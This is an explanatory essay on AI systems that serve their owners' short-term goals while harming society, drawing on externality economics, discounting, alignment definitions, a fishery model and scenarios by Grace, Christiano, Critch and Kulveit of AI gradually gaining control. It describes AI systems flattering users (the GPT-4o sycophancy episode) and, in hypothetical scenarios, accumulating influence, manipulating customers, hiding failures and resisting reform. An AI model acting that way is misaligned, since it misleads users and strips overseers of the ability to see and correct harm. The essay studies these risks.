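# AI systems that serve short-term commercial goals and harm society in the long run

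## How an AI system can serve its owner now and harm society later

An AI system can do what its owner wants and still leave society worse off. The owner benefits early, through sales, output or hours saved, while the harm comes later, affects other people, or both. Economists have long described this pattern in polluting factories. It matters for AI because a more capable system pursues whatever goal it has more thoroughly, including a goal that leaves out most of what people care about.

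The standard example comes from *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace for AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of advanced AI. A company runs an AI system that optimises aggressively for mining coal. The system is useful to the people who run the company in the short term, but in the long run it harms them and everyone else if it gains "the resources and control to mine coal to a destructive degree". More generally, the paper claims that systems whose objectives roughly match people's short-term goals are likely to serve those goals in the short term, but may harm society at large in the long term.

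The example depends on the condition about resources and control. A program that tells engineers where the seam runs cannot strip a valley, because people still buy the machines and sign the permits. Such a program could become destructive in two ways. It might acquire money, machinery and authority until nobody can stop it, which is the kind of danger one would expect on a page about extinction risk. Or the company might stay in charge throughout and hand over more and more of the mine because each step is profitable. The second route requires only that the owners do not bear most of the damage, and they may go ahead even when they foresee it. Grace gives the mine one sentence and no data, so the example illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

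### The terms

An *objective* is whatever people build, train or tell a system to increase. A supermarket's coupon program might aim to increase the value of the average shopping basket. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, but a pupil can raise the mark by memorising old papers without learning much. Similarly, tonnes of coal are a fairly good proxy for a mining company's prosperity until the company has more coal than it can sell, or the town around the pit is no longer fit to live in.

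*Private gain* is the benefit to whoever owns or uses a thing. For example, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus gets home twenty minutes sooner. An *external cost*, or negative externality, falls on people who did not agree to it and receive no compensation. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an International Monetary Fund explainer, gives the example of a home owner near a factory smokestack. The factory pays for its fuel and labour but not for the home owner's worse air, so its private costs are lower than the costs to society, and it produces more than it would if it had to pay all of those costs.

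*Social welfare* is the well-being of everyone affected, including people who live later. A town deciding whether to build a bypass has to weigh quicker journeys for thousands of drivers against noise for forty households, and the answer depends on how it combines their well-being. Economists call a rule for doing this a social welfare function. A utilitarian rule sums everyone's well-being with equal weight, so it probably favours the drivers. A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the well-being of whoever ends up worst off, so it may well favour the households.

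A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down future gains and losses. Prest (2020), in *Discounting 101*, gives the example of a home owner considering a more efficient washing machine. The price is due today, but the savings on water and electricity come over years, so a home owner with a high discount rate buys only if the savings are much larger than the price. With a discount rate r, a future value FV that arrives in t years has a present value of PV = FV/(1 + r)^t. Because t is an exponent, the choice of r has little effect on the present value of next year's gains and losses but a very large effect on the present value of those a century away.

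### Whose goals the system serves

People who work on AI call a system "aligned" when it pursues the goals that people want it to pursue, but this definition doesn't specify which people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. *Direct alignment* means that a system's goals are consistent with its operator's, even if it harms others. *Social alignment* means that its goals are consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

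They explain the difference with two invented cases. Ted writes a program to screen job applications. He wants no racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program finds correlates of race, such as names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias in the data. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model for a social network and sets it to maximise *engagement*, meaning use of the service as measured by clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. The model succeeds, but it also sharply increases political polarisation, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. This is a failure of social alignment, because the model did what its operator asked but harmed the public.

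Korinek and Balwit also describe a version of Mark's story in which the polarisation dismays him. The model and the damage are the same, but this counts as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the model a goal narrower than his own. Inspecting the software would not reveal which kind of failure had occurred, because that depends on what the operator wanted.

The two failures need different remedies. Ted has reason to repair his program, and better engineering will help him. The Mark who does not care has no reason to repair anything, and better engineering would give him a recommender that polarises people more efficiently, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, taxes and social norms for the second problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find both senses of "alignment" in current research. Some researchers call a system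 aligned when it reliably does what its developers intend, while others call a recommender misaligned with values such as social cohesion even when it works as designed. They also separate harms that come from incompetence, as with Ted's filter, from harms that come from "misdirected competence", of which the coal mine is a clear example.

An AI system can be honest with its user and still harm society. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) contains an allegory about a village that tells its genie to value honesty above all else. The genie refuses every dishonest wish but grants a greedy one. The wisher leaves satisfied, and such satisfaction spreads the use of genies, while the village is harmed over the long run. The same conflict between the user's interests and society's arises with *AI agents*, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents*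 (2025) points out that an agent that reliably pursues one user's goals, with no further constraint, may be just what a malicious user wants.

Harm to society is hard to define. A firm whose AI system wins customers from a rival harms the rival, and most societies permit that. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system which displaces some jobs may still be worth having if it creates enough value. They ask that the balance of benefits and harms be the one society would choose, but society often has no single choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, turns individual preferences into a complete and rational ranking for the group. Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially misaligned when it contradicts the rankings on which people broadly agree. Where people disagree, the concept offers no guidance. The coal mine is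 an easy case on this test because it eventually harms everyone, including its operators, whereas in most real cases some people gain and keep their gains.

The mine also differs from Mark's recommender in that the coal system meets Korinek and Balwit's definition of direct alignment this year but stops meeting it later, once the company's own people start to suffer. Their definitions don't specify a time period. The claim therefore concerns when the effects occur as well as whose interests count, and the two are worth keeping separate.

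### Three harms in one claim

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that engagement is a flawed objective for social media because its time horizon is too short and its boundary is too narrow. The short horizon leads to harm to users later, while the narrow boundary leads to harm now to people outside the transaction. When an objective has both faults, the damage can reach people who are not yet born. The coal mine example is vivid because it combines all of these harms, but that also makes it a poor guide to what to measure.

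An AI system can help its users now and harm the same users later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues of about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some had a tutor based on GPT-4, a *language model*, which is an AI system trained on text to write answers. These students did 48% better than students without AI on practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the tutor. The harm fell only on the students, and it arose because a student who is stuck wants the answer, while in the exam the same student wants to be able to solve problems without help.

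The harm also seems to depend on the tutor's design. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127%, and the students who used it showed no detectable deficit in the exam. Other trials suggest that AI can improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later, although they were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. Randomised trials suit these questions because the same person may gain now and lose later, and researchers can test that person both times. But a trial that lasts a week or a term cannot measure the effect of ten years' use.

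People may keep using a system that harms others now, even if they understand it fully and judge their own interests correctly, because the harm falls on someone else. For example, a person who has never opened a social media account can be harmed when neighbours believe a rumour that their feed keeps showing them. A trial that randomly assigns users to have the feed or go without would probably miss this harm, because non-users are not in the sample. If the feed sours the politics of a whole town, it also affects the comparison group living there. Researchers therefore have to compare towns or markets, or study the third parties directly.

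Future people cannot complain, vote or take their business elsewhere when a decision made today harms them. Burning coal is a clear example, because the warming from greenhouse gases released today lasts for hundreds of years, as Prest notes. How much that harm counts in a decision now depends on the discount rate. A benefit of $1,000 in 200 years is worth $2.71 today at a rate of 3% a year, but only 39 cents at 4%. A project that costs $1 today and delivers that benefit would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 3% and fail it at 4%.

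CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* recounts a dispute over climate policy in which Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of 1.4% and William Nordhaus used 4.3%. At Stern's rate, it is worth spending up to $24.90 now to spare people $100 of damage a century from now, compared with only $1.48 at Nordhaus's rate. Uncertainty about the right rate favours using a lower one. Prest calculates that if 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct over 200 years, the equivalent single rate is 1.35%, well below the average of 4%.

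This disagreement is partly about facts, such as what return an investment will earn, and partly about ethics. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that giving future generations less weight only because they come later "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Others reply that societies have tended to pass on more wealth than they inherited. Future people cannot take part in experiments, so the evidence has to come from physical records and models. Better data would still not settle the ethical part.

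### Fast gains and slow harms

A firm can usually see the gains from its AI system within days. The harms may take years to appear and be spread over millions of people who don't track them. If a system costs fifty million people one dollar each per year, the total loss is fifty million dollars a year, but hardly any of them would notice their share, let alone trace it to software.

A company's tests can miss even a harm that appears quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it markedly more prone to *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tried the new version on a small group of users, and their ratings and usage patterns looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt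 slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company relied on the user data. It began to withdraw the update within days, and its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This flattery was obvious enough for people to notice over a weekend, but a milder kind that weakened their judgement over two years would have produced the same good ratings without causing alarm.

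In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for the mistake of training models on what users prefer in the moment, as a proxy for what benefits them and society over time. They give several reasons why the slow effects are missed. Diary studies and panels that follow people for months are hard to run at scale. People use AI alongside everything else in their lives, so it is hard to attribute a change to one behaviour of one model. The findings also generally arrive after developers have built the model. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) similarly criticises single-session tests, which measure how good an answer seems but capture very little about regret or gradual over-reliance.

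The research literature has had the same gap. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI systems' ethical qualities from 257 papers. Most of them examined the model or its output. The paper found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. All 205 measures concerning harm to society at large dealt with loss of information or with the environment. None covered political, cultural or socio-economic damage, so they would have missed the harm done by Mark's polarising recommender. The database search ended with papers from August 2023, and newer work may have filled some of the gap.

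Fan compares two sources of evidence on how AI affects learning. Usage records cover millions of conversations and contain the task and the output, but they do not show whether the user could later manage alone. Trials do measure this, but they have about a thousand participants at most. Fan therefore draws a deliberately narrow conclusion, that the evidence does not establish that AI is eroding people's skills across the population, and that existing measurement could not detect such a decline if it were happening.

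## Arguments that people will use such systems even when they foresee the harm

Better measurement would prevent these harms only if people stopped using a system once they knew about the harm. Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts paper that the coal example comes from, argues that many people would keep using it. She says a person can strongly prefer that humanity survives and still have good reason to do something that makes extinction slightly more likely. She is responding to the common reassurance that almost nobody would deploy an AI system they believed might wipe out humanity.

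Most of the loss falls on other people, so whoever makes the choice has reason to take more risk than would be best for society. Each choice also adds very little to the total danger, and holding back achieves even less if others will go ahead anyway. Grace thinks such situations would be common in a world where advanced AI is dangerous, partly because the disaster may come decades after the decisions that caused it. People also care far less about future strangers than about themselves today. Grace's evidence is that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people, who would benefit more from it.

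### The choice as a rule

The paper contains no formula, but its argument amounts to a rule. A person uses the system if

G > w × p × H × d

Here G is the private gain, and w is the weight the person gives to other people's losses, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as their own). The variable p is the added probability of harm from this one use, H is the size of the harm, and d is the chance that abstaining makes a difference. A society that could decide once for everybody would set w and d to 1. The smaller a person's w and d, the more often they will use the system when society would decide against it.

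In Grace's first case, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000, so the AI lawyer saves them $9,900. The client believes that AI lawyers have bad aims of their own and that the money flowing to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and cares about this. Grace puts no figures on the harm, so those used here are invented. Suppose that losing control of the future would cost each of eight billion people the equivalent of $1 million, which makes H $8 quadrillion, and that hiring the AI lawyer for one more case raises the probability of that loss by one in a hundred billion. With d at 1, the expected harm to humanity is $80,000, about eight times the saving. The client's own share of it is a thousandth of a cent. A client who gives strangers 1% of the weight they give themselves counts only $800 of the harm, which is less than the saving, and so hires the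 AI lawyer. If a million clients do the same, they save a total of $9.9 billion and impose an expected harm of $80 billion.

In the second case, a developer must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off, which would badly damage the developer's career. The developer believes that models become a threat to humanity at some scale, and puts the chance that this model is the dangerous one at 1% (p = 0.01). The developer values humanity's future highly, but at less than ten times that career (w × H < 10, measured in careers), so the expected loss from deploying is less than a tenth of a career. If calling the project off would set the developer back by half a career's value, the developer deploys the model, and would do otherwise only if humanity's future were worth more than fifty careers to them.

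The client goes ahead mainly because p, the probability of harm, is tiny. The developer doesn't have that excuse, since on the invented figures a 1% chance of the full harm is an expected loss of $80 trillion. The developer's decision depends on how much one person values their own career compared with everybody else's future. The developer is probably easier to stop, because few people are in a position to train the largest model in the world and a government can find them, whereas nobody can watch every client who needs a lawyer.

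The last factor, d, needs more careful treatment than it gets in the paper. If the client pays for the human lawyer, nobody else hires the AI lawyer for that case, so the client avoids a small contribution to humanity's loss of control, unless that loss will happen regardless. If a developer quits, however, a colleague or a rival company may train much the same model a month later. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a good reason when someone else would step in, but not when each person's harm adds to the total, as with carbon dioxide emissions.

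The rule also includes only consequences. Many people refuse, without estimating p, to do things that are illegal or that they would be ashamed of. Taxes and legal liability can also change the calculation by reducing G for whoever causes the harm.

### Bob and the business-strategy AI

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of Bob, who is considering an AI system that plans business strategy. The system will make the difference between a thriving business and a struggling one, which will change his life. Bob suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably doesn't hesitate to use it, just as businesses don't hesitate to run petrol vehicles even when the people involved expect climate change to be a catastrophe.

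The rule strongly favors using the system in Bob's case, because his gain is large and certain and one more customer hardly changes the outcome. The delay also makes the harm count for less. At a discount rate of 3%, Bob would divide a harm 200 years away by about 370 before considering who would suffer it.

In the story, the AI systems gather resources and influence over the centuries and finally invest everything in the universe in many nominally successful twenty-first-century businesses. Grace asks how to classify this. People who write about AI disasters often sort them into misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI wanted it and its makers didn't; and accident, where those in power didn't want it but it happened through error. Bob's case has elements of all three and doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It sounds like misalignment because the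 strange values that won were the AI's. It also sounds like misuse because Bob foresaw the outcome and preferred it to a long human future in which his business did worse. And it could be an accident, since the legislators and engineers who left the decision to Bob may have made a mistake.

Grace concludes that the outcome needed both Bob and the AI. If so, changing what either did would have prevented it. Bob would still have become rich, without harm to the future, if the AI system had planned his strategy without keeping what it acquired, or if a law had stopped him from buying a system that kept it. The comparison with petrol vehicles supports only the claim about human behaviour, because businesses kept buying vehicles but the vehicles never gathered influence of their own.

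*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. One gap is that a goal with a short horizon gives a system little reason to seize control. Taking over a country is slow and dangerous, and if a system's only goal is this quarter's coal, a takeover would not advance that goal before the quarter ended.

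This is a good objection to the idea that a coal system would plot its way to power, but customers may not want systems with such short horizons. Bob wants a business that still thrives in ten years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the most useful tasks involve preparing for the future and acquiring influence that can be used flexibly, so developers will look for ways to train systems over longer periods. Whether the resulting goals would extend from one year to a hundred is an open empirical question. Systems could also gain power in a way that hardly depends on their horizons, because people hand over control a piece at a time and each handover pays for itself.

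### When a whole society does what Bob did

Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test a hundred messages and keep whichever wins the most votes, but it cannot test whether victory would give those voters the society they want. Institutions already lean towards goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to worsen this imbalance by searching through far more strategies than people could try.

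In the first part of his scenario, the proxies work at first. Companies deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, and police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. As optimisation gets stronger, more of the profit comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and more of the apparent security comes from hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice these problems and fix the proxies. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand the work to systems chosen by trial and error, which also pursue measurable goals. Millions of systems then work against later attempts at reform, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for some time, and they may never reach a consensus that things have gone wrong.

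In the coal example the damage is easy to see, and a government with enough power left could close the mine. In Christiano's scenario, society loses both the ability to see the damage and the power to stop it. A society would learn that something was wrong from crime figures, company accounts and the news, but the systems in his scenario are optimising all of them. This harms the present public, who are misled, and future people, who inherit a world that nobody controls.

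Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, finds this hard to believe. He argues that firms that chase easily measured short-term results should lose to firms that don't, because a company's survival depends on what actually happens to it. A firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and a firm that pressures its customers to stay this month loses them over several years. Ngo adds that the largest technology companies hold hundreds of billions of dollars in cash, so competition doesn't force them to take every shortcut, and that governments already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller disasters. He expects an unusual amount of support for stopping a catastrophe that unfolds slowly.

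Christiano answers that survival and long-run profit are also easy to measure. Firms do well partly because their short-term measures lead into these longer ones, so competition would favour systems that pursue profit over decades, but it would not make them care about anything else. This seems right. Ngo's reply also works best for harms that eventually affect the firm through its customers. A coal company that plans for the next fifty years will avoid flooding its own market, but it pays nothing for its smoke, so long-term planning alone gives it no reason to burn less. Ngo has since withdrawn part of his criticism because he had misread Christiano as describing narrow systems that cannot plan.

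Carl Shulman raised a different doubt in the comments on the post. He thought the halfway state would not last, because people who had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the ability to do so would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow period might look quite brief to an onlooker. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the scenario was his picture of failure rather than his forecast. He has since become more worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

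### Chains of automated firms

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is to blame. In one, companies adopt AI tools that advise managers, and later ones that replace them, because the more automated companies close deals faster. These companies trade more and more with one another in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their operations gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

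A robust agent-agnostic process is one that carries on in much the same way whoever performs its parts. Critch gives wars and economies as examples. If one company in the web refuses to automate, it loses its contracts to a competitor. In terms of the rule, d is close to zero for every company, even if every director would prefer the process to stop. In the coal example, a government or the company's own shareholders could restrain the single company involved. Closing that mine would achieve little in Critch's version, because the automated steelworks would buy from another one.

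Christiano disputes how much of the damage comes from competition. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also automate fully, make the same trades and produce about as efficiently. He asks when such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If it never would, the production web becomes lethal only because individual systems are misaligned, and the remedy is to fix each of them. This argument is persuasive about things shareholders own, but less so about a river that nobody owns, which a company can ruin while serving its shareholders well. Korinek and Balwit would call that company's AI directly aligned but not socially aligned. Christiano and Critch may therefore both be right, Christiano about losses to shareholders and Critch about losses of things nobody owns.

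### Institutions that no longer need people

The coal example doesn't explain how a mining system could come to control so much. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in which nobody seizes control. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. That dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Companies have to pay workers and please customers, and states need people's taxes. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and the share paid to labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

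If AI systems do the work more cheaply, companies and states lose much of their reason to look after people, yet each step towards that outcome is profitable. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay human workers minimum wages, make social contributions and meet safety standards, but few such rules apply to AI. Once workers expect machines to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, which makes employers more dependent on the machines. Companies that keep close human oversight lose out to competitors that don't. And if people try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, the companies that profit from automation can spend some of their new wealth on influencing government policy.

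Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher result. In the milder one, people grow richer in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, but their influence over the economy shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks wealthy. Whether the milder result is a harm depends on how much one values influence over the future as well as comfort. They argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either result.

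The change would also be hard to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared advanced AI systems to employees who together have become much more powerful than their employers. By then, he argued, almost no one who does anything in the world, counting AI systems as "people", would want to undo the change.

All this requires AI to replace people across most of the economy before anyone can react. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this is unlikely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its large effects to take decades. A new technology delivers its benefits only after organisations have rearranged their work around it, and organisations are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, regulators, courts and companies have time to adapt, as they did to earlier technologies.

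Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the opposing view on speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely managing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies, while political institutions move at their usual pace. But AI companies are about the fastest adopters imaginable, and a ministry or a coal mine will take longer. Slow adoption does not rule out harm, however, because harm can also happen slowly. People have understood for decades what burning coal does to the climate, and they have kept burning it.

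The stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is its appeal to working institutions, and some recent evidence supports it. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. A government that can do this has not lost control. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the government could do it because it still depends on its citizens, and that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to. The two sides therefore disagree about whether institutions will act while they still have the reason and the power, which a scenario cannot settle.

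### The developer's choice in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic, a developer in roughly the position Grace imagined, had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

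This counts against the crude version of Grace's argument, in which developers who foresee a danger always go ahead. It is a weaker test of the rule itself, which predicts that developers will hold back when doing so loses them little. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, at $83, and the price had since dipped below that. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. The essay contained several announcements, so the delay may not explain the rise, but investors clearly didn't treat the package as a disaster. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had complained in September that Amodei was very worried about AI's dangers but not enough to postpone the share sale. Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One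 commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

Anthropic did not stop altogether, for reasons close to Grace's last step. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, illustrated the logic with numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if one of its rivals does. Then if only Anthropic stopped, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points rather than stay the same.

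This calculation is weak because every company can make it. If each of five companies believes that it is the 80% company and the others are the 60% ones, all five race, and at least some of them are wrong. The calculation also ignores the possibility that they all slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down. Parekh reports that in September, within a day of Amodei's call for a slower pace, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it, although the head of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Agreeing in public is easy, but it suggests that "others will act anyway" describes what companies do without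 a deal, and that some of them would prefer one.

A company's choice may also change what its rivals do, which the rule ignores. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and those companies then become more interested in the practices. If that works, one company's restraint spreads to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that when a leading company races, it also pushes others to race. Both effects mean that a company's decision whether to slow down affects more than its own models, so setting d near zero may be a mistake that suits the company.

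Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its research.

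Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland expects more from this, estimating that if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same forecasting model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence ("ASI"), with a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They point out that research continues with the previous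 model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their results aren't independent confirmation.

The delay was only partly meant to postpone dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft of the model even if those capabilities arrive on almost the same date, and the estimate doesn't cover that benefit. Still, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably needs an international agreement. Amodei's developer turned out to be more willing to hold back than Grace's, but so far only by an amount one company can sustain.

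### What scenarios can establish

The cases of Bob, the production web and the rest are useful because they show that a catastrophe is possible and how it could come about. Bob's story shows that a sensible man with a business to run might be enough to cause one, even without malice, foolishness or a malfunctioning machine. A scenario can also point to a mechanism that can be tested, such as whether competing firms really do drop the ones that keep human oversight.

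A story cannot show how often its mechanism operates or how much damage it does. Adding detail tends to make a story more convincing but less probable, since each detail is one more thing that has to happen. Christiano concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on his post, worried that readers would fixate on one vivid story and take it for the main danger.

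The lawyer case has the same problem on a smaller scale. At the invented probability of one in a hundred billion, the expected harm is $80,000, and society would be better off if the client paid for a human lawyer. At one in a trillion, the expected harm is $8,000, which is less than the client saves, so society would be better off with the cheaper lawyer. Nobody knows the true probability to within a factor of ten, or probably even a factor of a thousand.

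## Economic models of extraction and of costs that fall on others

Fish and coal are easier to quantify than the danger from an AI lawyer, because people have long counted and priced both, and economists have had simple models of them since the 1950s. An AI system that finds fish faster or digs coal more cheaply changes a single number in those models, and a reader can work out the effects by hand.

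### A fishery that anyone may enter

In the summer of 1951 the economist Scott Gordon studied the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for the Canadian government. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* that he found lobster catches had not risen in years, although far more fishermen were setting far more traps, and that the fishermen earned little. He thought this was because nobody owned the lobsters. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation happens because the sea yields no *economic rent*, the profit left after all costs, including what the crew and the money could have earned elsewhere.

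Such a fishery is *open access*, meaning anyone may fish there, so no one gains by leaving fish for later. Three years after Gordon's paper, the biologist Milner Schaefer combined Gordon's economics with an equation for how fish populations grow, and textbooks now call the result the Gordon-Schaefer model. *Bioeconomic Models*, from a manual by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains the model in three steps.

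- The stock of fish, X, grows by rX(1 − X/K) a year. K is the most fish the water can support, and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce and have plenty of room. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and slow again when the water is crowded, and it is fastest when X is half of K.
- The fleet catches qEX a year. E is the number of boats, and q, the *catchability*, is the share of the stock that one boat takes in a year.
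- Profit is pqEX − cE, where p is the price of a tonne of fish and c is the yearly cost of a boat.

New boats arrive as long as fishing is profitable. They stop when a boat's catch, worth pqX, only just covers its cost c, which happens when the stock has fallen to X = c/(pq). This level doesn't depend on the stock's growth rate r or carrying capacity K, so for the same p, q and c, the fleet fishes a slow-breeding species down to the same level as a fast-breeding one. The biology affects only how many boats that takes.

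A hypothetical bay can support 1,000 tonnes of lobster (K = 1,000), with r = 0.4 and q = 0.01. Lobster sells for $10,000 a tonne and a boat costs $40,000 a year, so in thousands of dollars p = 10 and c = 40. Boats stop entering when the stock falls to 40/(10 × 0.01) = 400 tonnes. A stock of that size grows by 96 tonnes a year, which is also the yearly catch. Twenty-four boats share the catch, each landing 4 tonnes worth $40,000, which equals the boat's yearly cost.

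With only 12 boats, the stock would settle at 700 tonnes and the catch at 84, and the fleet would make $360,000 a year. Under open access, this profit disappears because each new owner considers only their own earnings. If a thirteenth boat joins, each boat lands 6.75 tonnes once the stock has adjusted, and the newcomer earns $27,500 above costs. But the other twelve used to land 7 tonnes each, so together they lose $30,000. This loss is larger than the newcomer's gain, but the newcomer doesn't have to compensate them. The same reasoning brings in more boats until there are 24. In this model, open access always attracts exactly twice the most profitable number of boats.

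### Doubling the catch per boat

Suppose an AI system predicts where the lobsters are, which doubles q to 0.02. In the first year the 24 boats land 192 tonnes instead of 96, and each makes $40,000 above its costs. But the stock grows by only 96 tonnes. Even if no new boats arrive, it drops to about 304 tonnes after one year, 243 after two and 200 after three. When the stock is at 200 tonnes, each boat again earns exactly its costs, so the stock ends up there. At that size it grows by 64 tonnes a year, enough for 16 boats.

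The bay therefore yields a third less lobster than before the AI system arrived, and its stock is half what it was. If the surplus boats left as soon as the stock reached 200, the large early catches would still keep the fleet's cumulative catch higher for about eight years than it would have been without the system, so the system would look successful in a five-year study.

Expecting a smooth path to 200 tonnes is also optimistic. At the new catchability, 24 boats take 48% of the stock each year, but the lobster population can't grow by more than 40% a year, so the boats would empty the bay if none left. The stock survives only because boats leave when they lose money, and an owner with a loan to repay may be slow to leave. In FAO's worked example of a large fishery, boats come and go for about 50 years before the numbers settle. FAO also warns that the model's prediction of survival doesn't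 hold if the species needs a minimum population to remain viable.

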